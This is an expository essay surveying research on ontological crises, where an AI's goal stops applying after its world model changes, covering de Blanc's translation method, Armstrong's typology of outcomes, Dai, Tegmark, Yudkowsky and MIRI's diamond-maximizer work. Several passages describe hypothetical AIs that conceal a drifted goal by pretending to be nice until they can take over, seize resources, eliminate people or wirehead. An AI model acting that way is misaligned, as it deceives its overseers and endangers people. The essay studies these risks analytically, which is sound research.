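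In De Blanc's problem, unlike in policy transfer, the maps between models cannot use reward, which would directly distinguish a good state from a bad one. The standard definition of bisimilarity requires two states to have the same expected reward as well as matching transitions. De Blanc has to leave reward out because the new model has no utilities until $\phi$ supplies them.

### Four squares become five

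Before running the method, de Blanc says he would expect the agent in the longer corridor to go to the right end. Less plausibly, it might stand one step short, since the corridor is longer than it thought. Any other answer seems counterintuitive to him.

His program searched by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a very different solution would be better. The program found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best result from ten runs. The table gives the map $\phi$, the resulting utilities, and the chance that each new square returns to itself after $\phi$ translates it into the old model and $\phi^{-1}$ translates it back.

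| New square | Old square under $\phi$ | New utility | Chance of returning to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1.000 |

The old utility function, written as a row, is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying it by $\phi$ gives the new one, which is the matrix's fourth row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent therefore walks to the right end, as de Blanc expected.

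The map $\phi^{-1}$ is less tidy. Suppose the agent moves left from the fourth of the five squares to the middle one. The old model's prediction starts with $\phi$, which translates the fourth square as the third of four. Moving left from there leads to the second of four, and $\phi^{-1}$ translates that as the second of the five squares with probability 0.715, the middle one with probability 0.270 and the left end with probability 0.014. The middle square is the correct one, so this step adds log(1/0.270), or about 1.31, to the total.

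Some blurring of this kind is unavoidable. If $\phi^{-1}$ sent each old square to exactly one new square, at least one of the five new squares would receive nothing. The translated model would then give zero probability to a move that does happen, and the divergence would be infinite. The 0.014, however, seems to be left over from the search, since moving that probability to the middle square lowers the total if the maps are otherwise unchanged.

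De Blanc observes that both round trips, $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$, come close to leaving every state where it was, so that an agent can nearly recover its original information. This is fair for a trip that starts in the old model. The end squares always return to themselves, and the middle two do so with probabilities of 0.851 and 0.856. (The printed matrix for this trip has an entry of 0.137 that should be about 0.001, since the probabilities in its column otherwise add up to 1.136.)

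On a trip that starts in the new model, however, the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as its left neighbour (0.360) or its right neighbour (0.355). No choice of maps could preserve all five squares. By a general property of matrix products, the five chances of returning must add up to the same total as the four chances for the trip that starts in the old model, and that total cannot exceed 4. The average over the five squares is therefore at most 80 per cent, and de Blanc's maps achieve 74 per cent. The lost information does not affect the agent's new utilities, which depend only on $\phi$.

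The corridor is also an easy test, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. Rewarding the sensor reading "right end" would have led to the same behaviour without any translation, although de Blanc generally rejects goals defined by sensor readings. His matrix also allows a check of a harder goal that he does not discuss. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, which looks the same as the second. Its new utilities would be the third row of $\phi$, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), which gives full value to the square next to the right end and about half to the middle one. This is a sensible interpretation of the old goal, and no single sensor reading could express it.

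### Two states that look alike

The method works less well when the models' predictions don't distinguish good states from bad ones. In an example that is not from de Blanc's paper, a lamp stands in a sealed room, where the agent can neither see nor affect it. The old model has two states, "on" with a utility of 1 and "off" with a utility of 0. The new model also has two states, $p$ and $q$. In each model, the states never change and both produce the same readings.

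One possible $\phi$ matches $p$ with "on" and $q$ with "off". All the translated predictions are then right, so the total divergence is zero. The opposite match also gives zero, because each transition term swaps the states on the way into the other model and swaps them back on the way out. The sensor terms do not change, because the columns of $A$ are identical. However, the new utilities of $p$ and $q$ are 1 and 0 under one match and 0 and 1 under the other. A map that divided each state equally between "on" and "off" would favour neither state, but it has a higher divergence than either match. A search from random starting values could therefore settle on the reversed goal as easily as the right one.

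The reversal does no harm in this case, because the agent can't affect the lamp. If the agent also has a button that toggles the lamp, both matches still score zero, because toggling works the same way whatever the two states are called. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the lamp is on, so its new model assigns $p$ a probability of 0.9. With the right match, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.9 and pressing it has an expected utility of 0.1. With the reversed match, these values are swapped, so the agent presses the button.

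The agent's belief could have identified the right match, because the state with a probability of 0.9 in the new model is presumably the one that had 0.9 in the old. But de Blanc's criterion compares only transitions and sensor readings, not how likely the agent thinks it is to be in each state. The reversal matters in this example only when the agent thinks one state is more likely than the other. If it had thought "on" and "off" equally likely, both actions would have had an expected utility of 0.5 under either match.

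The lamp example also shows that two of de Blanc's requirements can conflict. If $\phi$ depends only on structure, it must translate $p$ and $q$ in the same way, because swapping their names leaves the new model unchanged. But such a map is not an isomorphism, even though the two models are isomorphic. The same conflict arises for any pair of isomorphic models whose states can be rearranged without changing any prediction, so predictive structure alone cannot always determine the translation.

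### Limits and early replies

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. In the corridor, $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ have 20 entries each. A model that records 20 independent yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and the two maps between a pair of such models would have about two trillion entries in total. He leaves it to others to find efficient methods for large, structured ontologies.

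The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, so it cannot handle an agent that receives a new camera. De Blanc lists further open questions, such as how to match models with time steps of different lengths and how to treat continuous models. The method does not cover the temperature agent at the start of his paper, because neither classical nor quantum physics is a finite state model.

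The user jimrandomh posted the paper on LessWrong on 21 May 2011, according to the site's list of posts on ontological crises. One early reader thought it premature to look for specific algorithms when choosing an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. In the coin example, swapping the true distribution and the forecast changes the result from 0.51 to 0.37.

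The asymmetry is easy to defend, because the measure is meant for cases where one distribution is treated as true. De Blanc's total treats each model as true in turn, so swapping the old and new models doesn't change it. But the reader was right that the choice of measure needed an argument. A measure with no infinite penalties would not force $\phi^{-1}$ to spread its probabilities so widely, and might select different maps.

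Thomas Colthurst (2013) replied in more detail on Google+, and reposted the reply on LessWrong in 2018 as *Thoughts on "Ontological Crises"*. He had what he called a big quibble and a small one. The small one was that an agent shouldn't usually need to construct $\phi$. Evidence strong enough to make a scientist adopt a new ontology, he argued, will generally also suggest how the old one maps onto it. Special relativity limited relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also came with rules for combining velocities and calculating the effect of an acceleration.

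This point matters more for the lamp example than his main objection does. If the agent's evidence shows that $p$ is what it used to call "on", the tie disappears. However, while physicists developed relativity by thinking in terms of the theory it replaced, a system that learns a new model directly from data may predict better but have no record of how its new states relate to the old ones.

Colthurst's main quibble is with $U \circ \phi$ itself. He imagines an agent on a line with positions 0 to 9, where each position's utility equals its number. The agent then discovers that there are really 100 positions, from 0 to 99. If $\phi$ divides by ten and rounds down, positions 30 to 39 all have utility 3, and utility jumps to 4 at position 40. Colthurst compares this to aliasing, the jagged effect that appears when a signal is sampled too coarsely. He thinks the agent would really want utility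 to rise smoothly, for example as $x/10$ at position $x$.

A commenter replied that de Blanc's $\phi$ is stochastic, so the new utilities are averages and need not jump. In the corridor example, if the four old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. This partly supports the commenter, because the middle square gets an intermediate value, but the steps are still uneven.

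Colthurst's own solution takes $\phi$ as given and begins with a prior that rates how plausible each utility function is. The agent picks the most plausible function that meets one condition: for each old state, the function's average over the corresponding new states must equal the old state's utility. His smooth function does not quite meet this condition, because $x/10$ averages 0.45 over positions 0 to 9, where the average should be 0. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing the agent's choices.

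The prior would have to come from what Colthurst calls meta-preferences. He suggests favouring utility functions that are simple to compute, that give similar values to states the agent can easily move between, and that respect any symmetry in how the agent's actions work. For the lamp, the symmetry preference would favour giving $p$ and $q$ the same utility, which would erase the goal. His condition on averages prevents that, but only if the agent already has the right $\phi$.

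Colthurst does not think mathematics can supply all the meta-preferences. Suppose a robot is programmed to be cautious about gambling with one resource, and later discovers another that its programmers never considered. Its original goal does not determine how cautious it should be with the new resource, and Colthurst says there is no predetermined right answer. He thinks programmers have to choose good meta-preferences as well as a good utility function, or the robot may behave in ways they did not expect. He jokes that evolution gave him a liking for sugar, a fear of spiders and a brain that believes in quantum wave functions, but no adequate way to translate the liking and the fear into terms of wave functions.

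In 2015, Sarah Constantin described the paper as a preliminary attempt with the essential message that small changes in an ontology should produce near-isomorphisms between utility functions. De Blanc actually asked for a near-isomorphism between the models, and in the lamp example even a perfect isomorphism can reverse a utility function. Constantin also treated a change of ontology as an action like any other. The agent predicts what it would do after the change using its current ontology, and judges the results by its current values.

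That check would catch the reversed lamp, because the agent could foresee that it would press the button and probably turn the lamp off, and it would reject the translation. But the check relies on the old model's predictions, and an agent in an ontological crisis has concluded that its old model is less accurate than the new one. Stuart Armstrong had already considered what an AI might do if attempts to translate its goal failed, in a post from October 2011.

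## What an agent does when its goal no longer applies

Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought de Blanc's approach sensible and asked what would happen if it failed. The LessWrong wiki dates his post, *AI ontology crises: an informal typology*, to 13 October 2011. His example is an AI that wants to maximise pleasure over time and believes in Newtonian physics, in which time passes at the same rate for everyone. It then discovers relativity, under which a fast traveller's clock runs slow compared with clocks on Earth. Armstrong suggests the AI might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move.

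Either policy follows from a natural reading of "time". At 99 per cent of the speed of light, each year on a traveller's clock takes about seven years on Earth. If the AI measures pleasure by Earth's clocks, a happy traveller stays happy seven times as long, so everyone should travel. If it measures pleasure by each person's own clock and adds it up at a fixed date on Earth, travellers accumulate less, so everyone should stay still. At the speed of an airliner, the two readings differ by less than one part in a trillion, so the programmers would never have had to choose between them.

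### Five degrees of damage

Armstrong sorts the possible outcomes by how badly the crisis damages the AI's understanding and its goal.

| Outcome of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't make sense of the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility function is scrambled, and it can't influence the result | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled, but it can influence the result | People may notice the change | Very high |
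| Its new utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise | The change is hard to notice | Maximal |
| Its new utility function resembles the old one with a little noise | Small chance of a milder outcome, since some precautions may still work | High |

He thinks the first outcome is very unlikely because the AI's own observations and deductions caused the crisis, so it presumably understands the new picture. In the third, the AI would still gather power and pretend to be nice until it could take over, but its goal might be bizarre enough to expose it. In the fourth, the goal looks familiar and the change is easy to miss. The new goal makes perfect sense to the AI, and only people would see part of it as noise. He thinks even a little noise is dangerous because human values are complex and an AI that gets part of them wrong will probably still be unfriendly.

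The ratings are Armstrong's judgement, and he gives no probabilities. The first commenter on the post doubted that a scrambled goal would be easier to spot, because an AI about as clever as a person would know that keeping onlookers happy would help it, whatever it wanted. That objection seems right, and it removes most of the reason for rating the third outcome below the fourth.

Readers disputed the second outcome most. Armstrong imagines a utility function that gives very different values to states the AI can't tell apart or steer between, such as different arrangements of molecules in rooms that look identical. Every plan then has about the same expected utility, so he expects the AI to become "catatonic".

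However, an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the higher expected utility, however small the difference. Suppose the new utilities are scattered at random between 0 and 1, and each action leads to one of 10<sup>20</sup> equally likely arrangements of molecules. The expected utilities of two actions will typically differ by about four parts in a hundred billion. If the AI could calculate a difference that small, it would act on it. The first commenter expected such an AI to amass resources to find out whether it could influence value after all, or to act for the sake of unlikely worlds where influence was easier. Another reader imagined that an AI that cared only about moving one speck of dust on a distant planet, which probably doesn't exist, would still take over the universe in case it did.

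Armstrong replied that he meant values the AI could not influence at all, and that acting to benefit some unlikely worlds would do harm in others. The second point explains his AI's catatonia only if the possible gains and losses cancel exactly, and an AI with any uncertainty about its situation has little reason to think they do.

Yudkowsky objected to both outcomes that Armstrong considered safe. He wrote that expecting the AI to stop is like picturing a confused person who spins round and falls over. An AI might contain a subsystem that manages memory and does a little planning. If the top-level goal stops ranking plans, that subsystem still works. Another part keeps rewriting the AI's code, now guided only by the memory manager, so the AI could end up as an agent whose purpose is managing memory.

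In 2001 Yudkowsky had hoped for an orderly shutdown in such cases, and he now explained why programmers would have to arrange it beforehand. An agent that found its utility function incoherent would ordinarily conclude that it wanted nothing in particular, so it would have no desire to shut down either. The original utility function would have to include a preference for shutting down quietly and harmlessly in that event, worded so that the AI did not try to make the whole universe quiet and harmless.

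### An agent that keeps its old ontology

The first commenter also questioned whether the AI in Armstrong's post could have a crisis. Its designers write its utility function and its prior, which is the agent's starting probability for each hypothesis, in one ontology. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is therefore stated in that ontology, so the utility function always applies. When its observations stop fitting that ontology, the agent either grows more and more confused or, if the prior is rich enough, finds a way to model them in the old terms.

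For example, suppose the temperature agent's hypotheses include every arrangement of classical atoms. Once its instruments detect quantum effects, its best hypothesis might be that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its sensors. The agent would predict its readings well, and its goal would still have a value in every state, because the hypothesized world is full of atoms. But the owners' room would be a set of numbers in the computer's memory, and any region with a classical temperature would be in the computer's hardware.

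By the definition in de Blanc's paper, this agent has had no crisis, but its owners may freeze anyway. As the commenter pointed out, a utility function may no longer correspond to reality in the way its human designers intended. Keeping one ontology permanently therefore guarantees that the goal is defined, but not that it is about the right things. The commenter also thought that people were unlikely to build an AI this way, and that it was more important for an AI to extend its values well to new situations of every kind.

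### The robot that collected coins

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, argued in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (18 December 2012) that people also hold on to their old ontology. The post begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model consists of everyday objects, school-level physics for moving them about, and rudimentary psychology for the people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is written for a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes.

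Dai thinks human values depend on a model much like the robot's. In daily life people divide the world into themselves, other people and mindless matter, and treat all three as basic. A person's pain works like a label attached to that person in the model. Selfishness is easy in such a model, because it only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. To be selfish, an AI that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was made of.

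To face the crisis fully, people would have to base their world model on actual physics and translate their values into it. According to Dai, nobody does this or knows how to. Instead, people keep their existing ontology and values and add special rules for using the new physics in limited circumstances. An engineer can use relativity to correct a satellite's clock and still think of colleagues as people. Dai calls this "rather clever", because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain.

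He doubts that the everyday model can last, because it gives no guidance for a future in which people have many copies of themselves, run on unfamiliar hardware or merge into group minds. Readers who saw no crisis in ordinary life asked for a present-day example, and one reader offered the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain that matters morally. The everyday model does not classify such cases.

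Dai also considers the possibility that human values have no principled translation into a new world model, because evolution assembled the old one from makeshift parts. People who can't accept an arbitrary translation would then be left with nihilism. He thinks LessWrong's writers dismiss this possibility too quickly, and asks why they are confident that human morality will survive an ontological crisis when they worry that an AI in one could do worse than crash.

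Dai rejects the wiki's example of the believer who loses faith. He argues that a world of gods, self, other people and matter is not very different from the same world with the number of gods set to zero, and that both are very different from a world of particles. Several readers thought he underrated the loss, because if somebody's only moral principle is to do what God wants, removing God leaves them with no principles at all. Dai doubted that anyone's values work that way. He suspected that people who profess such a principle have many other motives and fall back on them.

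### The search for immortal souls

The physicist Max Tegmark brought the problem to a wider readership. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it promotes compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that a goal such as making human life meaningful might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

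He concludes that the only goals certain to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent are those stated purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy or entropy. He knows of no such goal that anyone should want. For example, a closed system maximises its entropy without help and ends up uniform and unchanging. Since people aren't the best solution to any known physics problem, an AI with a precise physical goal could probably achieve more of it by eliminating them.

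Yudkowsky answered a draft by email on 3 September 2014, and Tegmark posted the reply on LessWrong. Yudkowsky agreed that no simple function of physics is worth maximising, but he thought physical goals were also vulnerable to crises. A goal defined over the exact states of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, loses its meaning if that theory is even slightly wrong. De Blanc's agent, whose goal was about atoms, had already illustrated this.

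Yudkowsky's definition of a crisis covers two situations. In the first, the utility function can't evaluate the world described by the hypothesis that best fits the evidence, as with the change-collecting robot. In the second, it can evaluate that world but assigns no value to anything in it. He put the AI that values immortal souls in the second group. If its utility function correctly counts the souls in any model of the world, the count will be zero in the models that best explain ours.

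Let $p$ be the probability the AI gives to worlds that contain souls. If every world without souls is worth zero, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$E[U \mid a] = p \cdot E[U \mid a, \text{souls exist}] + (1 - p) \cdot 0.$$

The second term is zero whatever the AI does, and $p$ multiplies the first term equally for every action, so $p$ doesn't affect how the actions rank. An AI that thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that souls exist ranks its plans entirely by what they would achieve if souls existed. Science will have ruled out most ordinary religious pictures of the world by then, so the AI would plan for worlds in which souls have somehow escaped detection. Yudkowsky thought this was an obvious possibility, but stressed that the AI's behaviour is undefined until somebody specifies more about its design. He also noted that the utility function stays the same throughout.

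Dai used the same reasoning in 2012. A commenter imagined a believer for whom God's displeasure outweighs any amount of other concerns, so that those concerns guide the believer's actions only once the believer stops believing in God. Dai replied that a believer who reasons from probabilities can't give God a probability of zero, so would go on acting as if God existed.

By the stricter definition, then, the AI that values souls has no ontological crisis, because its goal assigns a number to every state. Like the agent inside the imagined computer, it has a mathematically well-defined goal but behaves in a way that is useless to the people who built it. A goal can also be undefined in a way that this kind of calculation can't repair. If the AI decides that "soul" is a confused idea rather than the name of something that happens not to exist, it can't describe a world with souls, so $E[U \mid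 a, \text{souls exist}]$ has no value either.

Tegmark's essay also argues that an AI might reject its goal, rather than lose it. People understand that evolution shaped them to pass on their genes, yet they use contraceptives. An AI might likewise come to understand its programmed goal and find it banal. Yudkowsky replied that evolution gave people a desire for sex, among other things, which they still have, but never gave them the goal of maximising their offspring. People who use contraception are rejecting a purpose that was never represented in their brains, so their example doesn't show that an agent will reject a goal it actually has.

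### Whether people know how to translate

In his email, Yudkowsky was cautiously hopeful about the original problem. He expected an AI to learn its values in terms of imperfect, high-level concepts such as "human", with a learning mechanism that also specified how to attach those values to new concepts when the old ones changed. He thought this would be hard to build but not impossible, since people have done something similar. They kept their intuitive grasp of happiness after discovering that brains are made of neurons.

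Dai disagreed in the comments. He thought de Blanc and Yudkowsky both treated the problem as finding out how people resolve such crises, when people have no general ability to resolve them. If he is right, researchers can't copy the method from human psychology and must first solve a hard philosophical problem. In 2013, Colthurst described a similar experience. He said he knew perfectly well how to translate his simple utility function into a more complicated universe, but that some higher-order preference kept making the translation seem wrong to him.

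Yudkowsky and Dai can both explain the example of neurons, so it doesn't settle the matter. Yudkowsky can point out that people still know who is happy. Dai can answer that they never translated anything, because "happy" is still a label in their everyday model, which neuroscience didn't change. The two accounts differ over cases where the everyday model gives no answer, such as animal pain or copies of a person, and people mostly disagree about those cases. This supports Dai's claim that people lack a general method, but it doesn't rule out such a method, and Yudkowsky only needs one to be possible.

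One reader of Dai's post proposed a general method. A person's senses and brain take in the world $w$ and produce a picture of it, $m(w)$. The person's values then give that picture a score, $v(m(w))$. Together, the two steps assign a value to the physical world, so human values were always about it. This has the same form as de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$, but $m$ has the advantage of being a real process that researchers could study. However, the method copies the mistakes in $m$. A convincing waxwork would count as a person unless the method also specified which of somebody's perceptions they would want corrected. It is also unclear what $m$ yields for a group mind that no human brain has ever had to picture.

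Tegmark thought the answer depended on what counts as a solution. He wrote that de Blanc's corridor has a clear best translation, but that a goal may also prove to be confused beyond repair, which he had meant the souls example to show. People could still look for happiness among the neurons after learning that it was not fundamental, whereas souls, if science is right, do not exist.

Another commenter proposed a third view, that crises lead to relativism rather than nihilism. "Myself" and "others" can be interpreted in terms of particles in several ways, and nothing forces a choice among them. The old utility function therefore didn't fully specify which actions were better until somebody picked an interpretation. Armstrong's example fits this view well. Measuring pleasure by Earth's clocks and measuring it by each person's own clock give the same results for everything that happened before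 anybody travelled fast, but lead to opposite policies after that.

### Crises as an argument about intelligence and goals

Later writers used ontological crises to argue against the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, defines it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. A strong form adds that such an agent involves no extra difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. The usual example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips.

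Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, agrees with Yudkowsky that people can handle ontological crises, but draws the unwelcome conclusion that their values shift in the process. Most people come through great changes of worldview, though a few kill themselves or join a cult. Gillis attributes this resilience to a loose sense of self. The same person has slightly different priorities when hungry in the morning and when walking about in the evening, and also simulates other people's points of view. A new idea reaches all these versions of the person, some cope with it better than others, and the results merge.

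Gillis argues that if an agent can survive an ontological crisis only by changing its values, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to such changes. A paperclip maximiser that never changed its goal could not do the science it would need to conquer the world, and people would see it coming and destroy it. This argument assumes there is no other way to survive, but Dai had already described an alternative. Physicists use one ontology to predict experiments and another to decide what to have for dinner, and an AI might do the same with paperclips. Gillis also concedes that the conclusion offers little comfort, because a dangerous AI would first drift to some other goal, possibly a very alien one, and then "eat the universe".

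In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers where people's values would end up as they improve their ontologies and reformulate those values "in a reasonable way". He counts convergence from different starting values in favour of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and divergence from similar starting values against it.

He gives an example of each. In the first, an egoist cares only about their own future pleasure, and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Both then accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. Little changes for the utilitarian, but the egoist now has reason to care somewhat about people who are partly them, and so moves closer to the utilitarian. In the second, two people who both refuse to coerce anyone come to see themselves as made up of many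 competing subagents. One decides that only coercing other people matters, while the other decides that bullying oneself with guilt is also coercion and stops doing it.

Ngo's test depends on what counts as reasonable. He admits that some reformulations will always diverge, such as pretending to have the old ontology and acting on the old values. Dai thinks nearly everyone does something close to this. Ngo responds by asking whether standards of rationality, which also change as people learn more about minds, will converge. He is more hopeful about rationality than about morality, though his best guess is that a complete understanding of rationality is impossible. On his account, the third view predicts that reasonable people won't converge, so evidence could bear on it.

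Some readers deny that values shift in such cases. In a LessWrong discussion, one compared a disillusioned believer to a child who comes home expecting cake and finds that nobody baked one. The child has learned a fact but still likes cake. Critics replied that God, unlike cake, is supposed to make other things good, and that a robot which valued only conscious experience would have nothing left to value if it learned that experience was impossible. The first reader accepted this and said that the universe would be worthless to such a robot. On this view the robot's values stay intact, but it has no more guidance than Yudkowsky's AI had once it stopped finding souls.

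The argument resumed with *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which the user lumpenspace posted on 30 April 2026. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that training and competition are unlikely to produce one, partly because ontology shifts would put it at a disadvantage. Each time such an AI revised its understanding of physics, it would have to work out again which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. Rivals that valued intelligence and power for their own sake would not have to do this, and would tend to outcompete it.

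The essay doesn't estimate how much work translating the goal would take, but there is reason to think it would take little. An AI would need to predict people to conquer the world, and people use paperclips, so it would need the concept of a paperclip whether or not it valued paperclips. Rivals that valued "intelligence" or "power" would also have to translate their goals, because these concepts are no more fundamental in physics than paperclips are.

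Replies to the post repeated the older dispute. One commenter remarked that physics students don't change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics, which is about as large an ontology shift as anyone has had. Another answered that losing belief in God can change what people want, and that more intelligent agents would go through more shifts, some of which would change their goals. Others objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds somebody could build, not which would win a competition. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay by Jessica Taylor that lumpenspace cites, had noted the ambiguity behind this objection. Saying that any goal "could in principle" accompany any level of intelligence may mean only that such an agent exists mathematically, while some combinations are far more likely than others.

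A commenter also pointed out that alignment researchers already consider it hard to preserve a goal through ontology shifts. Lumpenspace replied that those researchers should then expect an AI to have as much trouble keeping a bad goal as a good one. That is fair, but an AI that stops pursuing paperclips doesn't necessarily adopt the goal its designers wanted, and lumpenspace doesn't claim that it would. The essay lists results that would count against its thesis, starting with increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major ontology shifts.

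## Ontology identification and the diamond-making agent

De Blanc's method starts with two models whose states the programmers can list. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers at MIRI studied a harder case, in which an agent learns its own world model in a form that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody can read. They used the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the objects a goal refers to in such a model. Their standard example was an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible.

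### Scoring an agent on diamonds

In MIRI's first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) treat the problem as part of defining what a good agent is. They compare this task with chess. Before anyone could have good reason to trust a chess program, they argue, people had to describe checkmate and the tree of possible moves exactly, even though the full tree is far too large to build. They wanted an equally exact description of the problem an agent faces in the real world.

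Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a way to score an agent $A$:

$$LH(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \cdot R_M(A).$$

Here $M$ ranges over the programs that could be the agent's environment, $\langle M \rangle$ is the length of $M$ in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that the agent $A$ receives from $M$. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) objects that this formula favours agents that are good at wireheading. MIRI announced the paper on 22 January 2015 (*New report*, 2015).

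Soares would rather score the agent on what happens in the environment. For a diamond-maker, that means replacing $R_M(A)$ with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Rewards are easy to read off because $M$ outputs them as numbers, but $M$ does not output carbon atoms. If it represents them at all, it does so internally, in an unknown format. Soares thinks that any detailed model of a world with diamonds must contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but he expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases in a quantum model.

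Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask how to find the ontology of a goal in a given world model, and which types of world model make this possible. The second question goes beyond de Blanc's paper, because designers could use the answer to choose a type of model in which they can find that ontology.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the same difficulty in a system that learns its goal from labelled examples. Programmers label possible outcomes with the amount of diamond in each, and write a tool that finds atoms in the system's first world model. The system then develops a nuclear model, in which protons, neutrons and electrons are basic. The tool finds no carbon in this model, so the system is indifferent between all outcomes under the hypothesis it considers most likely. Its actions depend on the tiny remaining chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. Learning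 a goal from examples doesn't avoid an ontological crisis if the labels refer to things in a model the system has abandoned.

Soares credits de Blanc with introducing the problem. However, de Blanc's rule starts from a list of the states in the agent's old model, and programmers may not have that list if the agent learned even its first model itself.

### Why diamond?

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that would make about as much diamond as physics allows, given a large enough computer. Nobody can write such a program, even though diamond is a much simpler goal than human values. The complexity of human values therefore can't be the only reason why nobody can write them down for an AI.

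He defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. That time is measured along each atom's own path through space and time, which already settles the question that Armstrong's pleasure-maximising AI faced when it discovered relativity.

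Even a goal this simple is easy to misspecify. An early version of the page defined diamond as carbon atoms bonded to three other carbon atoms, and a commenter asked whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms bond to three others in graphite, so an agent built to that definition would have made graphite instead of diamond.

Yudkowsky simplifies the task further by running the agent on a computer separate from the universe, with no other agents present. He thinks the main remaining difficulty is then ontology identification. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* divides this into "unknown substrate" and "unknown representation". In the first, programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since protons consist of quarks and quarks might consist of something else. In the second, they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model.

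AIXI is an extreme case of unknown representation. Its hypotheses are programs that predict its inputs. If AIXI has a webcam, its designers know what a program's output means, because the output has to match the webcam's data. They have no general way to interpret the rest of the program, even if that includes a model of every atom in the world.

In an extreme example from Yudkowsky, a program predicts AIXI's inputs by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has a reason to predict them. To extract the number of diamonds, a utility function would have to decode that universe, locate the civilisation, decode its thoughts and find its concept of diamond. Even then, it would succeed only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was around AIXI. A function that could do all this might still fail on a program that simulated the atoms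 directly.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

Yudkowsky next considers AIXI-atomic, an agent whose hypotheses the designers can read. He imagines that its programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and that they allow only hypotheses that are simulated universes of classical atoms, stored in one fixed format. A carbon atom is an object with the code 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, so the utility function only has to count the 6s with exactly four other 6s in their lists.

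He makes two concessions to get it working. The simulated physics includes whatever adjustments are needed to reproduce everything the programmers have observed so far. Each simulated universe also contains a single special computer that runs the agent, so the agent can use that computer's location to predict its webcam data. The agent updates its probabilities on what the webcam shows, calculates the expected amount of diamond after each action, and takes the action with the highest expected amount.

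In our universe, the agent will eventually see evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. None of its hypotheses treats these as basic, so it will probably conclude, like the temperature agent that kept its old ontology, that an enormous classical computer is simulating quantum physics. AIXI-atomic will then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Yudkowsky does not predict what it would do, but it would have no reason to make diamonds here unless that somehow affected the universe outside.

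He also observes that an agent that believes only in atomic universes behaves the same way as one that cares only about them. AIXI-atomic gives zero probability to universes made of quarks. A second agent could believe in such universes but give them all the same utility. Like the AI that values souls, it would rank its plans entirely by what they would achieve in atomic universes, because its plans make no difference to its goal in the others.

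AIXI-atomic considers only atomic universes, while the second agent also considers other universes but gives them a utility of zero. The two agents make the same choices if they agree on how likely each atomic universe is relative to the others. Suppose the second agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its universe is atomic, and two plans would yield 10 and 12 tonnes of diamond in atomic universes. The second agent expects 10 and 12 millionths of a tonne, AIXI-atomic expects 10 and 12 tonnes, and both choose the second plan.

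Allowing an agent to believe in more kinds of universe will therefore not help by itself. If designers let AIXI-atomic consider quantum universes, its choices would stay the same until they also gave it a way to count diamonds there.

Designers today could write nuclear and quantum physics into the agent from the start, but Yudkowsky points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something may underlie them too. If a design depends on current physics being final, he wants its builders to at least flag that assumption.

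### Utility rebinding

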